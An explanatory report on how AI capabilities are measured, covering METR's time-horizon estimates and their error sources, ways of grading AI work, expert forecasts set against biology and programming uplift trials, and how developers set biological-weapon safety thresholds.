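A time horizon in hours is much less exact than it looks. METR's March research note tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same data, and most of them lowered the horizons of recent models. METR had already corrected a mistake in its own calculation that had raised some of them by up to about a quarter. The note lists these as the main remaining sources of error in the 50% horizon:

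| Source of error | Possible effect on recent models |
|---|---|
| Which tasks happen to be in the set | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| The shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Errors in the human times | About 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

A model's time horizon can fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR treated all of those attempts as successes, the model's 50% time horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9, although its 80% horizon almost doubled. The extra successes made the fitted curve start higher and fall more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

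Errors in the human times can make models' horizons look too long or too short. METR suspects that it has overestimated how long humans need for many of its longest tasks, which would make the best models' horizons too long. But METR uses only successful human attempts, and a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

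Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on METR's chart represent equal progress. In their analysis, tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. The leading models passed that range long ago, but difficulty could level off again, or rise unusually fast, among tasks longer than anyone has tested.

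Horizons also depend on the subject. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems from the Project Euler website, concludes that a horizon summarises performance on one benchmark and is not a fixed property of the model.

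The growth trend has held up much better than the individual horizons. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, the new horizons were mostly within the old margins of error. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, even though a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated the models' abilities without converting them into hours and then rescaled the results, they got a chart almost identical to METR's.

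The trend is more robust than the individual estimates because many errors affect every model alike. Suppose three successive models have measured horizons of 2, 4 and 8 hours, and METR has overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two. The true horizons are then 1, 2 and 4 hours, which double just as fast.

An error that grows with the length of the task would not cancel out this way. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, for example, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and AI progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

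## Deciding whether the work is good enough

A program, a person or a language model has to decide whether an AI system's work counts as a success, and two careful graders can reach opposite verdicts on the same work.

### Code that passes its tests

Software developers write automatic tests, small programs that run a piece of code and check the result. These tests are quick and apply the same checks to every AI system, but they cover only what the developers thought to test.

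In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that none was ready for use, although four had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and one got the main function wrong. The staff estimated that each of the four would take a person 26 minutes to fix, on average.

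That was a small sample from one model, and the reviewers didn't work on the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) improved on both points. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes that AI had written to solve problems in SWE-bench Verified. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

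The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was still about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, so nearly a third of it came from maintainers being strict or inconsistent about anyone's code.

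Many of the rejected changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR thinks better prompts could fix much of this. Each model also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a reviewer comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. There was only weak evidence that the gap was growing.

Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from real projects can be "overly strict", because developers write them to check one particular solution. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found valid code for only one.

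Marking correct answers wrong was much more common in physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check answers that had been marked wrong on six benchmarks. One question asked for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the scoring program gave it zero because the official answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal. On that benchmark, 40 of the 56 answers marked wrong were correct.

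### Professionals as graders

A program can't easily check whether a sales presentation is good, so GDPval used professionals to judge the work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work, and a typical task takes a professional about seven hours. Other professionals in the same occupation then received the request, any reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of finished work. They ranked the pieces and explained their choices. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beats or ties with the human professional's.

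This takes many hours of human work. Each model attempted each of 220 tasks three times, and three people graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average.

The graders could sometimes guess who had done the work. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who recognises an AI's work may mark it down or up for that reason.

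Two human graders agreed on 71% of comparisons. If ties are rare and each side wins about half the time, they would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.42. Some of this disagreement is probably about taste. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy, so graders who weigh these qualities differently will favour different models.

Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the original 2025 study, with 47.6% wins or ties. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 outperformed professionals on GDPval, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says New AI Model GPT-5.2 Unlocks ‘Even More Economic Value’*.

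More recent scores come from AI graders. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has a panel of AI judges choose between two models' work on the same 220 tasks, as it explains in *Intelligence Benchmarking*. It turns the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, with one reference model fixed at 1600. These are the top three on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*:

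| Model | Rating | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 1856 | ±27 |

On the usual Elo scale, the chance that a model wins a comparison is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is its lead in points. The 266 points between Claude Opus 5.5 and the reference model mean that the judges would prefer Claude's work about 82% of the time. The nine points between first and second place mean 51%, and the margins of error are larger than that. None of these ratings shows how often the models beat a professional, because they only compare models with one another.

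Even a comparison with a professional's work doesn't show whether an AI's work is usable, because the winning document may still be too poor to send to a client and the losing one may be good enough. To find out how much of an AI's work is good enough, graders need a fixed standard.

### Moving the pass mark

The nine-point scale that Mertens and colleagues gave their evaluators is a fixed standard. Scores of 1 to 3 mean an answer isn't useful, and 4 to 6 mean it would be useful after edits. The top three scores are for answers that, without edits, are minimally sufficient (7), of average quality (8) or of superior quality (9).

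Besides the usual pass mark of 7, Mertens and colleagues fitted curves for the two higher ones in the March version. The three curves give these success rates:

| Pass mark | One-hour task | Eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient (7 or more) | 63% | 56% |
| Average quality (8 or more) | 52% | 45% |
| Superior quality (9) | 28% | 24% |

All three rows describe the same answers. A company that sells AI could use the pass mark of 7 and say that AI succeeds at 63% of one-hour tasks, while a sceptic could use the pass mark of 9 and say that AI fails at 72% of them. In this data, raising the pass mark from 7 to 9 lowers the success rate by 35 percentage points, while keeping it at 7 and making the task eight times longer lowers the rate by only about seven points.

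The right pass mark depends on the job. Minimally sufficient work may be fine for notes of an internal meeting, but a law firm would want better for a document it files in court. Some answers that score below 7 are valuable too, since a 6 needs only minor edits and could still save a worker most of the time the task would take. Forecasts also depend on the pass mark. The March forecast for 2029 is for minimally sufficient work, and Mertens and colleagues expect similar success rates at superior quality to take several years longer.

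### Language models as graders

Human grading is slow and expensive, so testers increasingly use language models instead. These models grade a finished piece of work, unlike the models that rate tasks for exposure.

Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader to imitate their professionals. It agreed with them on 66% of comparisons, while two professionals agreed with each other on 71%. Under the same assumptions as before, that five-point gap is a drop in kappa from about 0.42 to 0.32. The researchers don't consider the grader a full substitute for people.

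The gap was larger in a test of fact-checking. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected 900 of small language models' answers to factual questions. One person marked whether each answer contained a false claim, and a second independently marked 300 of them. The two people agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81. Seven language models and several simpler programs did the same task, but their agreement with the human labels was substantially lower.

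Much of the disagreement came from the judges' instructions. Benchmarks like these supply a short reference answer to each question. Suppose the question is who painted *Guernica* and the reference answer is "Picasso". A model that replies "Picasso, in 1937" is right, but a judge told to accept only what the reference supports will count the date as an invention. Most errors under such prompts were rejections of correct answers. When Valjakka and colleagues told the judges to look for false claims instead, agreement with people improved in most cases. More capable judges were not always less prone to this error.

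Under the first prompt, the judge favoured shorter answers because it marked answers down for adding true details. Testers often worry about the opposite bias, towards longer answers. A judge's preference for long or short answers can therefore depend on its prompt, so testers should measure it under the prompt they will use. One way is to pad some answers with filler and see whether their grades change.

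A model may also prefer its own work when grading. Valjakka and colleagues labelled the cases in which a model had judged its own answers and didn't base their main conclusions on them. The risk is greatest when one model does all the grading. An earlier version of GDPval-AA used only Google's Gemini 3 Pro as its grader, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still came first, so any bias Gemini had towards its own work wasn't strong enough to put it first. A panel of judges reduces the effect of one model's preferences, but not of preferences the judges share.

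### When the experts are wrong

Human experts usually write the answer key, and their mistakes affect the results more as AI improves. Suppose 4% of a test's official answers are wrong, and a system never gives the same wrong answers. A system that is right on 50% of questions will score 48%, which is hardly different. One that is right on 98% will score about 94%, so its apparent failure rate triples from 2% to about 6%, and most of the answers marked wrong are actually correct.

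In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists, each of which would typically take a leading expert about a day or less. A physics answer is often a long formula that people can write in many equivalent ways, and using a language model to decide whether two formulas matched would add another source of error. The researchers therefore specified values for the quantities involved, so that the answer would be a number that was hard to guess. For example, one problem is to calculate how fast hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a material, given the particles' mass and speed and properties of the material.

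At first GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several problems wrong. When the specialists looked again, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and in each of these cases Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. Its final score was 49 out of 50. The problem it missed asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and Chandra and colleagues concede that the intended solution does not strictly follow the terms of the question. After the final runs, they found two problems that left a convention unspecified and adjusted the grading to accept the conventions the models had chosen.

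*PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, warns that getting the right number doesn't by itself show that a theoretical argument is valid. Astra's score is therefore strong evidence that it can do hard calculations, but weaker evidence about the quality of its arguments.

Flawed answer keys are common in physics tests. Of the 308 supposed errors that Ansari and colleagues examined, 194 came from a bad question or a wrong official answer, 95 came from the grader, and only 19 were the model's own mistakes.

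Their corrected scores need careful interpretation, however. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of expert-written problems, rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the researchers removed 86 of the 202 questions as flawed. If the model had answered all 86 incorrectly, removing them would have been enough to raise its score to about 82%, which is above the corrected score. The new score is therefore only as reliable as the experts' decisions about which questions to remove. The experts reviewed only questions that the model had repeatedly failed, so they would have missed any flawed question on which the model happened to match a wrong official answer.

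The result for CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, is more convincing. The experts reviewed all 50 questions, whether or not the model had passed them. They repaired 29 and removed only one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61% to 87%.

In physics, an expert who disagrees with a model's answer can redo the calculation and find out which answer is right. This is much harder when checking takes weeks in a laboratory, or when the answer is a matter of judgment. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of beginners working on biology problems, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) warn of a point where "even human experts can no longer reliably evaluate LLM performance". They didn't measure how well experts grade, so this is an opinion, but the physics results make it plausible. If an expert rejects a model's answer and nobody can check it independently,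 either the model or the expert could be wrong.

### A procedure for grading

These steps catch many of the problems above, and they work for human and AI graders alike:

1. Hide who did the work. Remove names from the files, and mix in some human work that has already met the standard, as METR did. If graders reject a third of that too, the AI's raw score is misleadingly low.
2. Have two people grade some of the same items independently, and report how often they agree, corrected for chance. If a language model will grade the rest, compare it with both people on those items first.
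3. Report the success rate at more than one pass mark, and say in words what each one means.
4. Recheck the items on which graders disagree with one another or with the answer key, and let the person who wrote the official answer see the system's working. Recheck a random sample of the passes as well, because correcting only the failures can never lower a score.

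## Cases where experts predicted a result that was then measured

Forecasts about AI are easiest to judge when researchers collect them in advance and then measure exactly what people predicted. Researchers did this in three studies of 2025 models. Experts underestimated how well AI would do on a written virology test, but overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory and experienced programmers working on their own projects.

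### A virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to give practical help with laboratory experiments. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. With five statements there are 32 possible answers, so guessing rarely works. Virologists averaged 22% in the expert results that Zhang and colleagues use for comparison. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resources except AI and their own colleagues.

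The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Respondents predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a virology test. The study itself, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median respondent expected this only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025.

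Researchers already knew that o3 outscored 94% of individual virologists on questions in their own specialities. But the forecast concerned the best of five teams, and a team can pool its members' knowledge. To test the forecast, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran a separate comparison between o3 and a group of top-performing virologists.

The median forecast was more than five years too late. The error mattered because the experts had said that such a score would raise their estimate of epidemic risk, and AI had already achieved it. They expected most of the other AI abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but the institute thinks AI had probably already reached one of those too, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

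### Beginners in a laboratory

A high score on the virology test shows that a model can tell good advice about an experiment from bad. An uplift trial, which compares people working with AI to people working without it, can test whether a beginner can use that advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind.

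In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory near Boston. They all had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The organisers set a goal for each task and supplied the equipment, but gave no instructions. Assessors who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

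The main result was the share of people who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that can't replicate by itself. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it. The median biosecurity expert's forecasts fell between those of the other two groups:

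| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The actual percentages were five people out of 76 and four out of 77. At a success rate of 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded, so the forecast for that group was wrong by far more than chance can explain.

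The trial is much weaker evidence about whether AI helped a little. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have come out ahead, with 7.8%. On the actual counts, the 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. This excludes the 15-point gain that the forecasters' overall medians imply, but not a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues' interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which doesn't exclude even the forecasters' ratio of 2.25 (27% divided by 12%).

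The trial was this imprecise because its organisers had also been too optimistic. They planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

Individual tasks had more successes and so give a better idea of the effect. These are the success rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial:

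| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though the one for growing cells comes close. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a model they chose after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, but much less than most experts had expected.

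The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the results, mainly because they overestimated beginners working without AI. They expected 30% of these beginners to succeed, more than four times the actual rate. Perhaps people who do this work every day forget how hard it is to learn. Their two medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by only 1.3, close to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task. With 17 virologists, this could easily be luck.

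Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their expectations about the trial itself changed more. The median forecaster now expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

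The new forecasts for 2026 may be an overcorrection. Half of them lay between 6% and 7.5%, a very narrow range given that the 2025 rate rests on four successes. Sampling error alone means the true 2025 rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%, and better models add further uncertainty about 2026.

The participants' opinions also changed between the second week and the eighth. People with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

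### Experienced programmers

The result of the best-known uplift trial in software was even more surprising. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers for METR. They supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

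The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. These experts read a detailed description of the trial and could earn at least $50 for an accurate answer, so they had some reason to think about it. The last column below applies each figure to a task that takes an hour without AI:

| | Change in time with AI | One-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
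| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| **Measured** | **+19%** | **71 minutes** |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time, so all the forecasts lie far outside it.

The programmers were fairly good at judging their own tasks, with predicted times that correlated at about 0.6 with actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged how much difference AI made, even after doing the work. One likely reason is that they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never saw how long it would have taken under the other condition, whereas a beginner whose cells keep dying gets much clearer feedback.

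Becker and colleagues used surveys, interviews and screen recordings to look for causes of the slowdown. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best, and they reported that it didn't use the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years on a project.

The experts' forecasts would have been reasonable for coding exercises. Two earlier experiments that used such exercises found time savings of 21% and 56%. In the experiment that found 56%, programmers built a very basic web server, which requires no knowledge of an existing project and probably resembles many examples in a model's training data. Becker and colleagues warn that their result doesn't carry over to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could save a lot of time.

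### Why the slowdown is no longer current

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had been in the first trial, AI now reduced task time by 18% (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 newcomers, the reduction was 4% (15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

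Some people refused to take part in METR's study because they didn't want to work without AI. Others left out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held tasks back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One person finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with the slower pace of working without AI.

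Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 70% on the other three. The average saving is (7 × 10% + 3 × 70%) / 10, or 28%. If the programmer submits only the seven tasks with the 10% saving, the trial will measure a saving of 10%, however carefully the researchers randomise.

Timing the tasks had also become harder. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so it was not obvious how many minutes to count for each task.

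METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". That is plausible, but it depends more on what participants told METR than on the measured times. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts METR's overall estimate at a 6% speed-up. The paper's own reanalysis finds a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour AI to see how much the missing tasks and people might matter. The 19% slowdown is still good evidence about experienced programmers using early-2025 tools on code they knew well, but it shouldn't be quoted as the effect of AI on programmers today.

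METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. The two can differ because people take on extra tasks when AI makes them quick. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but doesn't matter much to the project.

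Even the lower figures may be too high. Looking back, the median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered mostly different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But METR's staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgment, gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey. METR also checked the public work of two respondents who claimed gains of at least tenfold and concluded that both were exaggerating.

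A more promising design gives everyone the same task, so that nobody can hold back the tasks that suit AI best. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures the difference between two models and can't replace the original comparison.

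### Did experts misjudge the step from test to use?

In these three cases, experts' forecasts were too low for a test score and too high for practical help. This suggests that they misjudge how much of a model's test performance carries over to people's work. The timing of the biology forecasts is consistent with this explanation. Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute about the laboratory trial in August 2025, months after o3's virology results, so forecasters who had just learned how good AI was at virology questions may have assumed that it would be nearly as useful at a laboratory bench. A co-author of the trial writes in an essay for METR (2026) that the result implies a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from test scores alone.

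But the forecasts came from separate surveys, so they can't show whether the same people make both mistakes. A better study would have one group predict a model's test score and its effect in a trial, then measure both.

The main forecasts were so far off that even imprecise measurements could contradict them, so the small samples in the two trials explain less of the mismatch than they first appear to. They do make it hard to say how much AI helped in the laboratory, and 16 programmers can't represent a profession.

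A more serious possibility is that the forecasters' optimism had little to do with AI. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects that social science experiments will find. Most forecasters in the laboratory study also overestimated how well the group without AI would do. Experts may expect interventions to work and people to learn quickly, in which case they would also have overestimated the results of a similar trial of a new textbook.

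The models in these studies are old, which limits what the results show about the tools of late 2026. The forecasts were still wrong, because people were predicting what the tools of the time would do. There is also still a gap between how models score on tests and how they perform at real work. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities. This is one employer's standard, and it concerns how well AI does the work itself, not how much it helps the staff.

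The beginners may also have used AI badly, so that it helped them less than it could have. The best evidence on this is Zhang and colleagues' study of beginners on written biology tasks. Across eight sets of questions and problems, AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times. The paper's headline figure, "4.16 times more accurate", compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the accuracy itself.

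On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, so with AI they beat the virologists' average of 22%. Yet the AI often did better by itself. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while beginners with AI scored 25%, about half as much. People who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, beginners with AI outscored the best model alone, 28% to 21%.

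Beginners do use AI badly, but this can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues' participants also used it imperfectly, yet they improved greatly on written questions. The laboratory participants had models of the same generation and improved much less. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different people and only ten people in Zhang and colleagues' study did the written questions (another 47 did the programming tasks). Still, it suggests that some of AI's benefit is also lost between a written answer and a successful experiment.

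Hong and colleagues describe several ways that can happen. Experts write test questions in precise technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong reply. Laboratory work also depends on handling materials cleanly and seeing whether cells look healthy, which may be easier to learn from a video than from text. On the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so people with AI ordered supplies sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones.

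Better use of AI might have reduced these problems. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. But neither heavier use of AI nor uploading more images predicted success at growing cells. This is only weak evidence that skill with AI didn't matter, because people who were struggling may have asked for more help. The METR essay adds that a trial can underestimate a model if users need longer to learn to use it, or if other companies later build better tools around it. Four new leading models came out during the trial.

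On this evidence, experts probably overestimate how much of an AI's good test performance carries over into practice, at least when people have to work with the AI on something difficult. They don't overestimate every practical quantity, and their 2025 forecasts of AI companies' revenue were much too low. People can buy and use AI faster than experts expect even if it helps them less than experts expect.

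### Faster coding, slower reviews

Becker and colleagues cite several other studies of programmers that counted lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (changes proposed to a project) and found that AI raised these counts by 14% to 51%. But the counts can rise without programmers getting more done, for example if they split the same work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the tasks in advance and measuring how long they took.

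Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made developers more productive at coding, but the gains did not fully carry through to the companies' software output. With AI agents, code review was the obstacle, because reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision.

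Arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a release takes 100 hours: 40 for writing code, 20 for reviewing it and 40 for everything else, such as deciding what to build and talking to customers. If AI makes writing code three times as fast, that part takes about 13 hours and the release takes about 73, so the team can produce 36% more releases in the same time. If the extra code also makes reviews take 25 hours, the release takes about 78 hours and the gain falls to 28%. An expert who knew only that AI had tripled the speed of coding could easily have predicted a much larger gain.

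## Choosing evidence for a safety threshold

AI developers have to decide on safeguards before anyone knows for certain what a new model can do. For example, by the time Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial in February 2026, the companies had released newer models than the ones it covered. Developers therefore set capability thresholds in advance and decide, for each new model, whether they have enough evidence to treat it as below those thresholds.

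### What developers accept as evidence

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI each have a lower and a higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | "CB-1": the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
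| Higher threshold | "CB-2": the model can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | "Critical": the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without people |

The companies differ more over evidence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model first takes automated tests with preset pass marks, called "indicative thresholds". If the model stays below them, a group of OpenAI leaders may conclude without further testing that it lacks the capability. Otherwise, they can order "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or sessions in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. The final decision also rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a score above the pass mark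 isn't decisive. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach.

Anthropic stopped committing to particular tests in October 2024. It argued that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be stricter than necessary, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide. It instead recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that neither misuse nor theft of a model will make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

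That is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if its competitors won't. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

A pass mark fixed in advance is harder to explain away after a bad result, but it can be out of date by the time a model reaches it. Requiring a "strong argument" instead lets a company consider new evidence, but also makes it easier for the company to persuade itself to release a model. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and would like outside bodies to judge such arguments eventually. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The policy requires outside review only when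 Anthropic's oversight trust requests it, or when a heavily redacted report covers a model past a separate threshold for automated AI research, so Anthropic can release a model after a close call on biology without outside review.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both allow for what a test may have missed. Google DeepMind sets alert levels on its tests to warn that a model may reach a critical capability before the next round of testing. The code, which companies sign voluntarily, requires a safety margin that accounts for testing that fails to bring out the model's full abilities, later improvements to the model and the past accuracy of similar assessments.

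### Steps towards a decision

None of these documents gives a probability at which a developer should act. A procedure that includes one could look like this:

1. Describe the harm and the steps by which someone would use the system to cause it. Ask specialists which of those steps stop most people today.
2. Before testing, compare the cost of missing a dangerous capability with the cost of needless safeguards, and work out the probability at which to act.
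3. Test the system on the steps that stop people, with strong elicitation. Start with tests so easy that any dangerous system would pass them.
4. If the system fails by more than the safety margin, treat it as below the threshold until the next test is due.
5. If it passes, apply safeguards provisionally while running harder tests and uplift trials.
6. Publish the estimated probability, along with the results that would change the decision.

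### The probability at which to act

Suppose that missing a dangerous capability costs 20 times as much as applying safeguards that turn out to be needless. Let p be the probability that the system has the capability. A developer that does nothing has an expected cost of 20 × p. One that applies safeguards has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p), because the safeguards are needless only if the capability is absent. Applying them is cheaper when

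20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21

which is about 5%. For any cost ratio R, the cut-off is 1/(R + 1). A ratio of 5 gives a cut-off of 17%, and a ratio of 100 gives one of 1%.

This assumes that the safeguards prevent all of the harm. If they prevent only half of it, applying them gives the lower expected loss when 10p > 1 − p, and the cut-off rises to 1/11, or about 9%. The higher cut-off doesn't make the system safer, so a developer with imperfect safeguards should also consider improving them or not releasing the model, and compare the expected losses of those options too.

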